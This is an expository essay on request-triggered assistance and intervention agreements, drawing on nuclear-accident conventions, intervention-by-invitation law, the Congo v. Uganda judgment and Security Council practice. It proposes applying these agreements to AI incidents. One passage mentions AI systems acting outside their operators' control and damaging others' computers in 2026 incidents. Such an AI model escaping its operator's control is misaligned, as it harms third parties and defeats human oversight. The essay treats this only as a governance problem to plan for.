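# Assistance and intervention agreements that activate only when the affected party asks, and their use for AI incidents

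## What is a request-triggered agreement, and what other triggers are there?

On 11 January 2013, France told the United Nations that it had responded that day to a request for help from Dioncounda Traoré, the interim president of Mali. *Intervention by Invitation* (Peters, 2019) lists the French military operation that followed, Serval, among recent cases based on a government's invitation, real or fake.

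Under a request-triggered agreement, outside help or intervention may start only after the affected party asks for it. States have made such agreements for armed crises, nuclear accidents and natural disasters. Other agreements let outsiders step in on their own judgement or on a collective decision, whether or not the affected party asks.

The *affected party* is the state, organisation or company that suffers the incident, or on whose territory or systems it happens. These can be two different parties, which causes problems later. The *assisting party* supplies the help or intervenes. A *fresh request* is one the affected party makes for a particular incident. *Advance consent* is permission it gives before any incident, usually by treaty or contract, for defined action under defined conditions. The *scope of consent* is the set of limits the consenting party places on purpose, place, means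 and time. *Proportionality* is a separate requirement that the action not exceed what the harm or threat calls for, and its legal source varies between agreements.

The Institut de Droit International's *Present Problems of the Use of Force in International Law* (2011), a resolution by a learned society of international lawyers, defines a request as a free expression of the requesting state's will that includes consent to the terms of the help. The International Law Association's *Use of Force* (2022), an interim report by a committee of specialists, notes that the intervening state sometimes solicits the approval it then relies on. The committee thinks this makes no legal difference if the territorial state validly consented before the operation began.

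### Four activation rules

Most agreements use one of four rules, or a mixture of them, to set outside action in motion.

| Activation rule | Who decides | How fast it can be | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh request | The affected party, during the incident; the assisting party then decides whether to help | Within a day if both sides are ready; otherwise as slow as the affected party's hesitation | The affected party notices late or will not ask; rivals each claim the right to ask; nobody answers |
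| Advance consent | The affected party, before any incident; someone must still judge whether the conditions have arisen | Almost at once, if the conditions are clear and the helper is prepared | The helper stretches the conditions; the affected party has changed its mind; other states reject the consent as too general |
| Decision by a collective body | The body's members, under its voting rule | As fast as the members can agree, which may be never | Rivalry among members blocks action; members override an affected party that had good reasons to refuse |
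| The assisting party's own judgement | The assisting party alone | As fast as it can move | Error, pretext, escalation; a disputed legal basis |

Advance consent could keep the affected party's agreement and remove the delay of waiting for a request, but lawyers dispute whether it works for armed help. The best-known case is the treaty under which Greece, Turkey and the United Kingdom guaranteed the constitutional order of Cyprus. They had to consult one another first, but if they could not act together, each reserved the right to act alone, solely to restore the state of affairs that the treaty had created. Turkey sent troops in 1974. Cyprus rejected the reading of the treaty that would have justified this, and the UN General Assembly urged the speedy withdrawal of all foreign forces.

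Defenders of such clauses appeal to a state's freedom to bind itself. Opponents answer that obligations under the UN Charter, including the ban on the use of force, prevail over any other treaty. Hafner (2009) takes a middle position in *Present Problems of the Use of Force in International Law*, the report that prepared the Institut de Droit International's resolution. He argues that a general right of military interference has no effect until the state concerned confirms it in the actual case, but that a clause specifying the conditions and character of the measures may be enough by itself. His example is the 1977 Panama Canal treaties, which let the United States use force only to defend the canal. He thinks one can easily argue that this would need no further request. The Institut's resolution, adopted two years later, is stricter and requires a fresh request in the specific case even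 where a treaty exists. It is not binding and covers only riots, isolated violence and similar disturbances short of civil war. Still, it shows that many specialists give little weight to permission a government gave years before the crisis.

A collective body offers a different safeguard, since no outsider can decide alone, but it can deadlock. Peters describes a UN Security Council too polarised to respond effectively to threats to the peace or authorise military measures. Regional bodies may agree more easily, and the African Union's right to intervene in its member states combines a collective decision with consent that those states gave by treaty.

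An assisting party that acts on its own judgement needs some other legal ground, usually self-defence, which is contested when the attackers are an armed group without a state behind them. In practice, governments combine justifications. The United States and its allies invoked both Iraq's request and collective self-defence when fighting the Islamic State. Peters asks whether two or three doubtful justifications can together make a good one, and leaves the question open. This suggests that an agreement should state which trigger applies, because the parties will otherwise argue about it afterwards.

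### The parts of an agreement

A request trigger only determines when help may start. The other terms of such an agreement are easiest to see in the United Nations' *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1987), which the General Conference of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted in September 1986.

Any state that has joined may ask for help, whether or not the accident began on its territory. It may ask any other member state, the IAEA, or another intergovernmental organisation, and it may send its request to other states through the IAEA. The company that runs the reactor cannot make a request; each state names an authority that makes and receives requests, with a contact point available around the clock. The request should state the scope and type of help needed, but if the government doesn't know this, the two sides can work it out together.

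Under the convention, states "may" ask for help but don't have to. No state has to provide it either, but one that receives a request must promptly decide whether it can assist and report its decision, along with the scope and terms of any help it could offer. Hafner notes that a state likewise need not grant a request for armed help unless a treaty requires it to. The IAEA has somewhat greater obligations, because it must make available the resources it has set aside for the purpose and pass the request on to others who may have what is needed.

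Once help arrives, the requesting state directs and coordinates it within its territory. The assisting party names someone who keeps immediate supervision of its people and equipment, in cooperation with the local authorities. This split sensibly leaves decisions such as which town to evacuate to the requesting state, and the handling of instruments to the foreign radiation team.

The text devotes more space to money and liability than to the request itself. The assisting party may help for free or ask for reimbursement, which it may later waive. When deciding whether to charge, it must consider the needs of developing countries and of countries without nuclear facilities. If the helpers cause death, injury or damage in the requesting state, that state normally may not sue them, and it takes over claims that third parties bring. It also compensates the assisting party for dead or injured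 personnel and lost equipment. These liability rules do not apply to wilful misconduct, and a state may opt out of them when it joins. The arrangement reduces the risk of helping but makes asking more expensive, which gives a government worried about the bill another reason to delay its request.

Either side may ask to end the assistance at any time, after consultation and in writing, and the two sides then arrange an orderly end. The Institut de Droit International lets a state that has invited foreign troops withdraw its consent at any time, regardless of any treaty. The rules probably differ because soldiers who stay against the government's will are a threat to it, whereas a radiation team that departs suddenly may leave a hazard only partly contained.

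### Notification, assistance and intervention

The same session of the IAEA's General Conference also adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). A *notification duty* obliges a party to tell others that something has happened, so that they can protect themselves. A state can meet that duty and still refuse all help, or it can ask one trusted neighbour for help without telling anyone else. An agreement that obliges companies or governments to report incidents therefore does not give anyone permission to intervene.

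The line between assistance and intervention is harder to draw, partly because lawyers use the words in overlapping ways. Hafner offers a workable test based on who commands. When a state lends soldiers to another government, that government is responsible for their acts if they serve under its orders, while the lending state remains responsible if it keeps command. By this test, assistance adds to what the affected party can do for itself, and intervention means that an outsider acts in its own right on the affected party's territory or systems. An intervention in this sense can still be consensual. The International Law Association avoids the phrase "intervention by invitation" because a valid invitation normally means that there was no unlawful intervention. It prefers "military assistance on request", even for large operations under foreign command, but admits that this label is imperfect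 too.

Notification can also serve as a check on the helper, because outsiders can then at least compare the claimed invitation with what the troops do. Under the Institut's resolution, the UN Secretary-General should be notified of any request that leads to military assistance. France addressed its letter about Mali to the Secretary-General, among others.

### The activation chain

The *activation chain* is a better measure of an agreement's performance than the number of its members or the quality of its clauses. It consists of the steps on which help depends: the affected party notices the incident, decides to ask, gets an answer, and receives help in time. The chance that help arrives in time is the product of the chances that each step succeeds, given that the earlier ones did. In a hypothetical example where each chance is 90 percent, help arrives in time in about 66 percent of incidents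 (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66). A single weak step can therefore make an otherwise good agreement fail. If the affected party asks in only 30 percent of incidents, help can arrive in time in at most 30 percent, however ready the helpers are.

The delays, for their part, add up. Help is timely only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to answer + time to deliver < time until the harm is beyond repair.

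The nuclear convention helps mainly with the last two steps. Its contact points and the duty to reply promptly shorten the wait for an answer, and member states tell the IAEA in advance which experts and equipment they could send. It helps less with the first two steps. The IAEA will help a state set up radiation monitoring, but only if the state requests that too, and the government alone decides whether to ask for help.

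The other activation rules change different steps in the chain. With advance consent, the affected party doesn't have to decide during the crisis whether to ask, though somebody must still notice that the agreed conditions have arisen. When a collective body decides, its vote replaces the request. When an outsider may act on its own judgement, nobody has to ask or answer, and the affected party need not have noticed anything. Each of these changes takes away some of the affected party's say.

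### Why make help wait for a request?

The main reason for a request trigger is to preserve the affected party's say over outside help. That party usually knows its own territory, reactor or network better than any outsider, and it will live with the consequences if the help goes badly. Requiring a request lets it choose the helper and set the scope of its consent. It also guards against outsiders who use help as a pretext for pursuing their own aims.

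The other reason is that such an agreement is plausibly easier to join, because a government that signs gives up very little. It need not ask for help or give it, and under the nuclear assistance convention it may opt out of the rules on immunity, liability and the settlement of disputes. The nuclear treaties are weak evidence for this, however. The notification convention, which imposes the firmer duty, had the three consents it needed on the day both conventions opened for signature, and it entered into force on 27 October 1986. The assistance convention did not get its third consent until 26 January 1987.

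However, the affected party may never ask for help. It may be unaware of the incident, embarrassed, afraid of the cost, or convinced that it can cope. A request trigger can't solve these problems because it leaves the decision to that party.

The harm may also fall on other states. Under the nuclear convention, a state downwind of a foreign reactor can request help even though the accident didn't start on its soil. But it can only authorize helpers to work within its own borders, so it can invite a team to test its milk and fields but not to go to the burning reactor. The government that can invite them there may see less reason to hurry.

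AI incidents raise the question now because they are likely to combine both worries. An *AI incident* is an event in which an AI system causes, or comes close to causing, serious harm, including by acting outside its operator's control. The company that runs the system may be the only one able to shut it down, while the damage occurs on someone else's computers, as it did in several incidents in 2026. That company has commercial and legal reasons to keep quiet. The victim may see an intrusion without knowing that an AI system is behind it, and so may not know whom to ask for help. Software can also do damage within hours, leaving little time for a board or a ministry to deliberate. A private firm can give a helper access only to its own servers, whereas a government can consent for its whole territory.

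## Who may ask for help, and when does a request count?

A government can invite foreign troops because it acts for the state, which has the right to keep them out. According to Fox's *Invitations to Intervene after the Cold War*, the UN Charter makes that right almost absolute, so the government may choose not to use it, and may ask foreigners to help with anything it could lawfully do itself. Fox adds that few scholars think this simple argument describes the law accurately. They disagree mainly about who counts as the government, and about whether even an undisputed government may ask for help in a civil war.

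### How consent makes an intervention lawful

The general rule is Article 20 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, finished in 2001. If a state validly consents to a particular act by another state, the act does not wrong the consenting state as long as it stays within the limits of the consent. This consent doesn't affect the claims of other states. If invited troops damage a neighbouring country, for example, that country keeps its claims because it did not consent.

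Lawyers disagree about why consent has this effect. James Crawford, who prepared the commission's draft, thought that an act to which a state has agreed in advance is not a breach, so the Articles did not need consent as a defence. The United Kingdom argued similarly when it fought the Islamic State, saying that the ban on force does not apply where the territorial state consents. The commission rejected Crawford's view and treated consent as a circumstance that removes the wrongfulness of an act. Peters (2023) describes the resulting puzzle in the introduction to *Principle and Practice of Armed Intervention and Consent*. The ban on the use of force is widely regarded as a peremptory norm, meaning a rule that states cannot set aside by agreement, so a mere justification should not be able to override it. The commission answered that consent can still matter when applying some peremptory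 norms, and that a state may validly accept foreign troops for a lawful purpose. The dispute probably makes little practical difference to a government that wants help, since its consent must be valid under either theory.

The leading judicial statement on who may ask comes from the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), a case about American support for the contra rebels, the Court said intervention is "allowable at the request of the government of a State" but not at the request of the opposition. It reasoned that if both could invite outsiders, any state could intervene in another at any moment and little would remain of the principle of non-intervention. The passage is an aside, because the United States had not claimed that the contras invited it. But the Court also assumed that governments can consent in its 2005 judgment on Uganda's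 troops in the Congo, and made no exception for civil wars.

Under the Nicaragua judgment, a state may also use force in collective self-defence, but only if the victim state has declared itself under armed attack and asked for help. An ally can't decide on the victim's behalf that it needs defending. Self-defence can justify force on the attacker's territory, whereas a state's consent covers only force on its own territory.

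### What makes a request valid

A request should come from an authority competent to make it, be made freely and before the action, and cover a specific operation. Others should also be able to establish that it was made. Most of these conditions follow from Article 20 and the Institut de Droit International's definition of a request. The Institut's 2011 resolution adds that the request must conform to the requesting state's international obligations.

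A request must come from a competent authority, which rules out regional governments and breakaway territories. Fox infers an apparent consensus on this from the reaction to the alleged invitations to Russia from South Ossetia in 2008 and Crimea in 2014. In Crimea, Russia also relied on a request from Viktor Yanukovych, the pro-Russian president who had fled Kyiv. His claim to speak for Ukraine was more plausible than a provincial administration's. However, the intervention ended with Russia annexing Crimea, and it is hard to see how a request to help Ukraine could have covered taking part of its territory.

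Holding a recognised office may not be enough either. When the United States and several Caribbean states landed troops in Grenada in 1983, they cited an appeal from the governor-general, the largely ceremonial representative of the Crown. Fox gives the case as an example of an invitation from someone who did not exercise governmental authority. The legal scholar Louise Doswald-Beck, whose 1986 article he relies on, found serious doubt about whether an invitation existed and whether the governor-general had the legal capacity to ask for military aid.

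The main problem in Czechoslovakia in 1968 was whether the government had consented freely, and Fox gives the case as an example of a coerced invitation. Soviet-led forces had entered the country to stop its political reforms. A government facing an occupying army may sign whatever the commanders put in front of it, so its signature is weak evidence that it wanted the troops.

In Hungary in 1956, the request came too late. The Soviet Union relied on a request from János Kádár's government, which was formed only after the military operation had begun, and the argument failed at the United Nations. If later consent were enough, an intervener could install a government that would give it. A state may forgive an intervention afterwards, but Crawford treated such consent as a question of how responsibility is enforced, which is separate from whether a breach occurred.

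Something close to this happened in Afghanistan in 1979. There was substantial evidence that the recognised communist government had not consented to the Soviet invasion and that Soviet troops had overthrown it. The government that came to power through the invasion then sent a delegation to the United Nations, which did not question the delegation's credentials. The intervention therefore fails the tests of both authority and timing. It also shows that diplomatic recognition is weak proof of consent, since other states may accept the new rulers for reasons unrelated to the original request.

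The requirement of specificity is easier to meet if the two governments put the terms in writing. In June 2004, as the formal occupation of Iraq was ending, the US secretary of state offered military assistance in a letter that listed combat against armed groups, internment for imperative security reasons, and searches for weapons. Iraq's prime minister accepted by letter. The UN Security Council attached both letters to the resolution that approved the troops' continued presence, so other states could read what Iraq had agreed to.

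Consent is harder to prove when a government gives it quietly. After 2001, Pakistan frequently agreed in private to American operations while condemning them in public. It also condemned the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, and the United States had to defend that raid on other legal grounds. In the Congo case, the Court inferred consent from the government's failure to object to Ugandan troops during an early period. But after closely examining the record of negotiations, it found that a later timetable for the troops' withdrawal did not amount to consent for them to stay. So the law does not require a written request, but an assisting party that relies on silence or a private understanding takes a considerable risk, because the host can deny having agreed and outsiders have little evidence to check the claim against.

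### Control of the country or recognition as its government?

Traditionally, whoever has *effective control* of a state's territory may speak for the state. This test avoids judgements about which government deserves to rule, but it also means a successful coup can transfer the power to invite foreign troops from an elected president to the officers who removed him. The alternative is to look at recognition or an electoral mandate. Recognition can be circular because, as Fox points out, an intervening state will almost certainly recognise whichever faction invited it. Governments also use recognition flexibly. When Germany evacuated its nationals from Afghanistan in August 2021, it relied on the continuing consent of the government that the Taliban had just overthrown.

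The two tests conflicted in Yemen in 2015. Abdrabbuh Mansur Hadi had won the presidency in February 2012 with 99.8 percent of the vote, under a transition plan that the Gulf states negotiated and the Security Council supported. The Houthis, an armed movement from the north, boycotted that election and took the capital in September 2014. They put Hadi under house arrest, and he and his cabinet resigned on 22 January 2015. On 24 March he still asked the Gulf states for help as president, and two days later a Saudi-led coalition began military operations.

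Hadi's request was very weak under a strict control test. But the Security Council reaffirmed his legitimacy and demanded that the Houthis stop exercising powers that belonged to the government. It noted his request and the Saudi response without expressly endorsing the intervention, and no Council member explicitly questioned its legality. Hadi had asked for support "in every form", so his request barely defined what the coalition could do. He and the Saudis also cited terrorism and outside support for the Houthis, but Fox finds little factual basis for either as a reason for the intervention. Fox describes Yemen as neither a weak nor an unambiguously strong case for letting an elected leader who doesn't control the country invite troops.

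Adama Barrow had even less control when he asked for help in The Gambia in January 2017, because he had never held power. He had beaten President Yahya Jammeh in an election, and Jammeh first conceded and then refused to leave. Barrow took the oath at the Gambian embassy in Senegal and appealed to the United Nations, the African Union and ECOWAS, the West African regional organisation. On 19 January the Security Council endorsed the African Union's and ECOWAS's recognition of Barrow as president but did not authorise force. Jammeh left the country on 21 January, with ECOWAS troops massed in Senegal on the Gambian border.

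Olivier Corten, a critic of pro-democratic intervention, questions whether the Gambian election was free and fair, and sees Barrow's lack of control as a problem. More generally, he worries that outsiders will use one side's supposedly democratic character as a pretext. Fox replies that the reported irregularities all favoured Jammeh. He also thinks that a collective finding removes much of the danger, because the intervener acts on someone else's judgement about who won. Fox sees no reason why a president who may appoint ambassadors and conclude treaties on the basis of that finding could not also invite troops.

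This seems persuasive for The Gambia, where a global body and two regional ones agreed. It is less persuasive for Yemen, where much of the international support went to the transition process. It also doesn't settle cases where international bodies disagree or say nothing. Control and recognition can also both be partial. The interim president who invited France into Mali in 2013 was unelected and had lost control of much of the north, but the Security Council treated him as competent to ask for help.

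### May a government ask during a civil war?

The strictest position is that no outsider may help either side once internal violence becomes a civil war. The Institut de Droit International adopted it in 1975, by sixteen votes to six with sixteen abstentions. Lawyers later called it *negative equality*, because the government and the rebels are equally unable to invite help. Its main basis is self-determination, the right of a people to choose its own political system. A government usually calls for foreign troops when it can't win alone, and that may well be because its citizens are deeply divided. Foreign troops could then determine the country's political system in place of its citizens.

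The 1975 resolution also warned that help for one side tends to bring in help for the other. The superpowers were then intervening in civil wars around the world, often on invented or doubtful invitations, and no international body could reliably judge which invitations were genuine. A flat prohibition made that judgment unnecessary. An EU-commissioned inquiry into the 2008 war in Georgia defended the rule partly for this reason.

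Peters doubts that strict abstention was ever the law. She also objects that it looks neutral but favours whichever side is already stronger. She adds that unrest is hard to distinguish from civil war, and that governments tend to deny they are in a civil war. Even the Institut's rapporteur in 1975 thought the resolution departed from the classical rule, under which states could help an established government at least until they recognised the rebels as belligerents. In 2011 the Institut left civil wars out of its new resolution, but it kept some of the earlier idea by prohibiting assistance whose object is to support a government against its own population.

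Those who think a government may always ask for help rely on the Nicaragua judgment. Corten and Dino Kritsiotis note that the Court called intervention at a government's request "allowable" rather than "allowed", which could leave room for further conditions. Fox answers that the obvious further condition is that the invitation be genuine. The Court had already found that the fighting in Nicaragua was an internal armed conflict. If it had meant to forbid help in such conflicts, Nicaragua could not lawfully have accepted assistance from Cuba, which the Court never suggested. I think Fox's reading is the better one, though a brief aside in a 1986 judgment is weak support for such a broad rule.

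Even on this view, a government can't authorise others to do what it may not do itself, so an invitation to join in war crimes would have no legal effect. It is less clear whether a government that commits atrocities loses its power to invite any outside help. According to Peters, the Syrian case does not settle this question. Other states criticised Syrian and Russian abuses but never declared that the Assad government had lost the authority to ask Russia for help. They also did not expressly affirm a right to help governments that commit massive atrocities.

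Help against transnational terrorist groups is the least controversial case. Supporters of abstention can accept it as an exception by arguing that a group which recruits foreigners and fights in several countries does not represent a people choosing its own future. But a government could call its domestic opponents terrorists to get help. The Security Council's sanctions list for the Taliban, al-Qaeda, the Islamic State and their associates is a partial safeguard, because it does not depend on the inviting government's word alone.

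The categories can be hard to keep apart, as they were in Mali. The forces fighting the government included both Tuareg separatists and jihadist groups, which were also fighting each other by the time France intervened. Some scholars treat the intervention as purely counter-terrorist. Fox disagrees, because the Security Council repeatedly distinguished rebels from terrorists and welcomed French action against "terrorist, extremist and armed groups".

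Corten takes a position between general prohibition and general permission. He presumes that help at a government's invitation is lawful unless its object and effects violate the population's right to self-determination. Because this test considers effects, it depends less on the intervener's private intentions, which are hard to establish. But Marxsen, in *Half-Hearted Multilateralisation of a Unilateral Doctrine*, doubts that the limit restrains states much in practice, since they can usually describe an intervention as counter-terrorism or as a response to someone else's interference. Corten himself concludes that such alternative justifications largely stop the principle of non-intervention from constraining states.

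### How the Security Council reacted after the Cold War

To see which of these positions international practice supports, Fox compiled 44 consensual interventions in internal conflicts that were under way between 1990 and 2016. He took them from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish research project that catalogues armed conflicts. He kept only interventions in which a foreign state sent troops to a main warring party. The conflicts had to be over government or territory and cause at least 25 battle deaths in a calendar year.

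He then recorded whether the Security Council, the General Assembly, three regional organisations and seven states approved, condemned or took no clear position on each intervention. Where either UN body had reacted, he did not record the positions of individual states. The results are therefore mainly about the Council and are much weaker evidence of what individual governments thought.

| Who received the troops | Interventions | Council approved | Council condemned | Statement taking no side | No reaction |
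|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government fighting rebels | 16 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Government fighting terrorist groups | 14 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Rebels | 10 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Government or faction claiming a democratic mandate | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 44 | 18 | 10 | 8 | 8 |

The Council reacted to 36 of the 44 interventions, or 82 percent. Fox elsewhere lists eleven interventions without a Council reaction, which would reduce the share to 75 percent, and his counts of pro-rebel and counter-terrorist cases each vary by one. These differences are too small to change the general pattern.

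The Council never approved help to rebels, which fits the Nicaragua judgment. It also never condemned an intervention against terrorist groups. Of sixteen cases of help to governments fighting ordinary rebels, it approved six and condemned three, so it has followed neither a rule that governments may always ask for help nor a rule that they may never ask in a civil war. The length and severity of a conflict did not explain the Council's reactions. Condemnations were most common for interventions that began before 2000, while the Council approved about half of those that began later.

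The General Assembly passed resolutions on 15 of the interventions, all of which the Council had also addressed. Where both UN bodies stayed silent, the regional organisations and states in the dataset mostly did too. South Africa was one of the few exceptions, as it supported its own 1998 intervention in Lesotho.

Fox concludes that the Council has not adopted the abstention rule, because it approved 18 interventions in conflicts that he classifies as civil wars. Marxsen objects that the Council might have approved some of them because outsiders were already helping the rebels, in which case even the 1975 resolution allowed help to the government. Fox replies that the Uppsala data record no earlier intervention for the rebels in any of the cases where the Council approved help to a government. When the Council spoke against help to governments in South Sudan, Guinea-Bissau and the Congo,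 it also did not give civil war as the reason. However, Uppsala classed six of the conflicts as purely internal, and the Council approved only one of those interventions. The sample is small, but it leaves some room for the idea that outsiders should stay out of a purely domestic struggle.

A bigger problem is that Fox codes very different Council responses as "approved". In Yemen, the Council only affirmed Hadi's legitimacy and noted his request. Most speakers at a Council meeting praised the British intervention in Sierra Leone in 2000, but no resolution mentioned it. Fox counts Ethiopia's 2006 intervention in Somalia as tacitly approved because the Council had several chances to condemn it and did not. Some of the condemnations are equally open to question. In Guinea-Bissau, the Council asked all foreign troops to leave after a peace deal, which may have been a step towards peace rather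 than a judgement on Senegal's original intervention.

The Uppsala data did not record invitations separately, so the evidence of consent rests partly on an assurance. A project member told Fox that the project would not have coded an intervention in an internal conflict unless the party receiving the troops had agreed. That assurance shows that a warring party accepted the troops, but not that every invitation was free, specific or made by a competent authority. The Council's judgments are also not impartial, because France, the United Kingdom and the United States carried out several of the approved interventions and each could have vetoed a condemnation. I therefore trust the contrast between help to governments and help to rebels more than the exact approval rates.

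Fox argues that the Council's reactions should count as evidence of *customary international law*, the unwritten law formed by what states do because they believe the law requires it. His reason is that the Council acts on behalf of all UN members under the Charter. The United States has argued that custom comes from the practice of states, and that treaties rarely if ever authorise international organisations to create it for them. If the United States is right, a Council decision may settle who could ask for help in one conflict without changing the rule for later ones.

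In either case, the assisting party often has to judge the request before the Council does. For example, the resolution welcoming the French operation in Mali came more than three months after the operation began.

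## How far may the helper go once invited?

An invited helper may do what the affected party agreed to, for as long as the agreement lasts, and needs another legal ground for anything beyond that. In a case on this point, the International Court of Justice (ICJ, 2005) found, by sixteen votes to one, that Uganda's military activities in the Democratic Republic of the Congo had violated the ban on the use of force, even though the Congolese government admitted that it had once let Ugandan troops in.

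### What Congo agreed to, and when the agreement ended

Laurent-Désiré Kabila took power in Congo in May 1997 on close terms with Uganda. Both governments wanted to control the rebels attacking Uganda from the Congolese side of the border. The ICJ's *Case Concerning Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005) records that Congo's own pleadings referred to authorised Ugandan operations from September 1997 onwards. In April 1998 the two governments signed a protocol agreeing that their armies would cooperate on border security. In early July, Congo let Ugandan units move to Ntabi, on its territory, to fight the rebels more effectively.

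By mid-1998 Kabila wanted less foreign influence, particularly from Rwanda, which also had troops in the country. On 28 July he announced the end of the Rwandan military presence and added that this was the end of all foreign forces in Congo. He did not mention Uganda, whose troops stayed and went into action in August at Aru, Beni, Bunia and Watsa.

Uganda argued that Kabila had told only the Rwandan troops to leave, and that he could end Uganda's permission only by formally denouncing the protocol. The Court agreed that his July statement was ambiguous, but held that Congo could withdraw its permission at any time without further formality, because the permission was older than the protocol, which had only continued it. Congo accused Uganda of invasion at a summit in Victoria Falls that closed on 8 August, and the Court held that any consent had ended by then at the latest.

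The Court thought the scope of Congo's consent mattered more than Kabila's wording. Congo had accepted action against rebels on its eastern border, in particular to stop them from operating across it. Even if that consent had lasted well beyond July, it would have covered only that place and purpose. The ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 19 December 2005* (2005) describes the August operations as "quite outside any mutual understanding" about Uganda's presence near the border. So Uganda could not have won just by showing that Congo had not properly withdrawn its consent.

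The judgment does not settle what happens when the consent comes from a treaty that sets a notice period. *The Virginia-Georgetown Manual Concerning the Use of Force Under International Law* (Graham, 2024), a set of rules drafted with a group of international lawyers, agrees with the Institut de Droit International that the host may still withdraw consent at any time, and does not require the host to give a reason. But the manual adds that the helper should have a reasonable period to remove its forces, during which the host may impose reasonable conditions. The helper may not use this period to finish its campaign.

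Without consent, Uganda had to rely on self-defence. On 11 September 1998 its high command had listed five objectives for operation "Safe Haven", including denying Sudan the use of Congolese territory and protecting Uganda from instability in Congo. The Court considered these objectives essentially preventive, since only one responded to something that had already happened. Uganda had not reported any attack to the UN Security Council in August or early September. The Court also found no satisfactory proof that Congo's government was involved in the rebels' attacks, so it rejected Uganda's claim of self-defence.

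Finally, Uganda relied on the withdrawal timetable in the Lusaka ceasefire of July 1999, which required all forces to stay where they were until they withdrew. The Court did not read this as consent, because Congo had agreed only to an orderly way of ending the troops' presence. A later agreement, signed in Luanda in 2002, authorised Ugandan troops to remain in the Ruwenzori Mountains until the two sides had set up security arrangements there. The Court accepted this as consent, but only for that area.

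### When overstaying counts as aggression

Under Article 3(e) of the UN General Assembly's *Definition of Aggression* (1974), a state whose troops are in another country by agreement commits aggression if it uses them in breach of the agreed conditions or keeps them there after the agreement ends. The International Law Association's committee also treats overstaying as a problem under the law on the use of force, even if the troops never fire a shot. Hafner infers from the same article that a state may lawfully use its forces abroad if it keeps to what the host agreed.

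The definition was meant to guide the Security Council, but the Council has rarely if ever used it to identify an act of aggression, although the ICJ has referred to it, according to the United Nations' *Definition of Aggression*, a short history of the resolution. Obregón Fernández (2024) points out in *La solicitud de asistencia militar o intervención por invitación* that Article 3(e) gained some force when states copied it into the statute of the International Criminal Court. That court can try individual leaders, though only for manifest violations of the UN Charter.

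Read literally, Article 3(e) would make a state an aggressor if its supply convoy took a forbidden road. The definition avoids this by letting the Security Council disregard acts that are not grave enough. Although Congo had asked for a finding that included aggression, the ICJ did not apply that label even to Uganda's intervention, which it called a grave violation of the ban on force.

### Where proportionality comes from

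A helper can stay within the request and still use too much force. Lawyers use the word "proportionality" for limits that come from different bodies of law.

| Source | What the helper must keep within limits | Can the host relax it? |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of the request | The action must fit the purpose, place, means and time that the host set | Yes, by agreeing to new terms |
| Law of self-defence, if the help answers an armed attack | The operation as a whole must be necessary to stop or repel the attack, and no larger than that requires | No, though the victim may ask for less help than the law would allow |
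| Human rights and humanitarian law | In armed conflict, the civilian harm expected from each attack must not be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. In policing, lethal force must be strictly necessary to protect life | No |

Suppose a government asks a neighbour to clear militants from a strip 50 kilometres deep along their border. An airstrike on two militants in a crowded market inside the strip would fall within the request but would probably violate humanitarian law. The neighbour's troops would violate the request if they marched 300 kilometres to the capital, even if they harmed no civilians and so complied with the humanitarian rule on civilian harm.

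The self-defence test applies to the operation as a whole. The ICJ did not need to apply it to Uganda, but remarked that taking airports and towns many hundreds of kilometres from the border did not seem proportionate to a series of cross-border raids, or necessary to end them. Some treaties add their own proportionality rule, as the 1969 Intervention Convention does for coastal states that act against oil pollution from foreign ships.

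### Must invited force also pass a general test?

A harder case is a government that asks for 50,000 foreign troops to deal with a few hundred bandits. If the troops behave well and harm almost nobody, they may stay within the terms of the request and comply with human rights and humanitarian law. Lawyers disagree about whether the operation as a whole must also be necessary and proportionate, as it would if it were self-defence.

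According to Graham, valid consent exempts the operation from the law on when states may use force, provided that the helper stays within the consent and does not use force against a third state. One argument for this view is that a government does not have to satisfy the law of self-defence when it sends its own army against bandits at home, so it is hard to see why it should have to when it uses another state's army.

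The opposing argument is that the ban on force protects the population and neighbouring states as well as the government, and they did not sign the request, so one government's consent cannot remove every objection to a war on its territory. Mary Ellen O'Connell, an American member of the International Law Association's committee, gave the committee a paper called *Necessity and Assistance*. She has long argued that necessity and proportionality are general principles that restrain every use of military force.

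How far the helper may go depends partly on why consent makes an operation lawful. On Crawford's view, an invited operation needs no justification. Treating consent as a defence leaves more room for extra conditions, but anyone proposing them must still show where they come from. Article 20 of the Articles on State Responsibility mentions only the limits of the consent. The same Articles expressly require countermeasures (otherwise unlawful acts in response to another state's breach) to be commensurate with the injury, so the drafters could have written a similar rule for consent, but they did not.

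The Congo judgment also fits the exemption slightly better, because the Court assessed the scope of Congo's consent by place and objectives and mentioned proportionality only when it discussed self-defence. However, neither side had asked it whether invited force must pass a further test. The exemption therefore has more support in the existing texts, but it leaves the size of an operation to a government that may ask for far too much out of fear. The two states can address this by making proportionality a term of the request. The International Law Association's committee left the underlying theory for its final report, due in 2026.

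### What no request can authorise

The helper is limited both by the rules that bind the host, which the host cannot waive, and by its own obligations. If the helper has joined a human rights treaty that applies to its conduct abroad, its soldiers remain bound by that treaty even if the host never joined.

The host also cannot waive the rights of other states. Graham gives the example of an attack on a third state's embassy, or on troops that state lawfully keeps in the host's territory. If the host lets the helper use its territory to commit aggression against a neighbour, the host also commits aggression under the 1974 definition.

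The Institut de Droit International adds that states may not give military help that conflicts with a binding Security Council resolution on the situation. The helper may not use its assistance to coerce the host into giving up control over its sovereign decisions. The host may not use foreign troops to get around its obligations, for example by handing them prisoners for interrogations its own police could not lawfully conduct.

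The most contested limit, Article 3 of the Institut's resolution, prohibits help whose object is to support a government against its own population. This wording could rule out nearly all help, because rebels and rioters are usually part of that population. But the resolution also permits help against armed groups or individuals, with full respect for human rights. Together, these provisions seem to allow help against a particular armed group and forbid help in suppressing a people's political choice.

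Corten finds support for this limit in the fact that states, when explaining their interventions, never openly say they are helping a government put down internal disorder. He admits that others read these statements as mere politics. Marxsen's objection weakens this evidence too, because a state can speak of counter-terrorism whether or not it believes in the limit.

### When the helper shares responsibility

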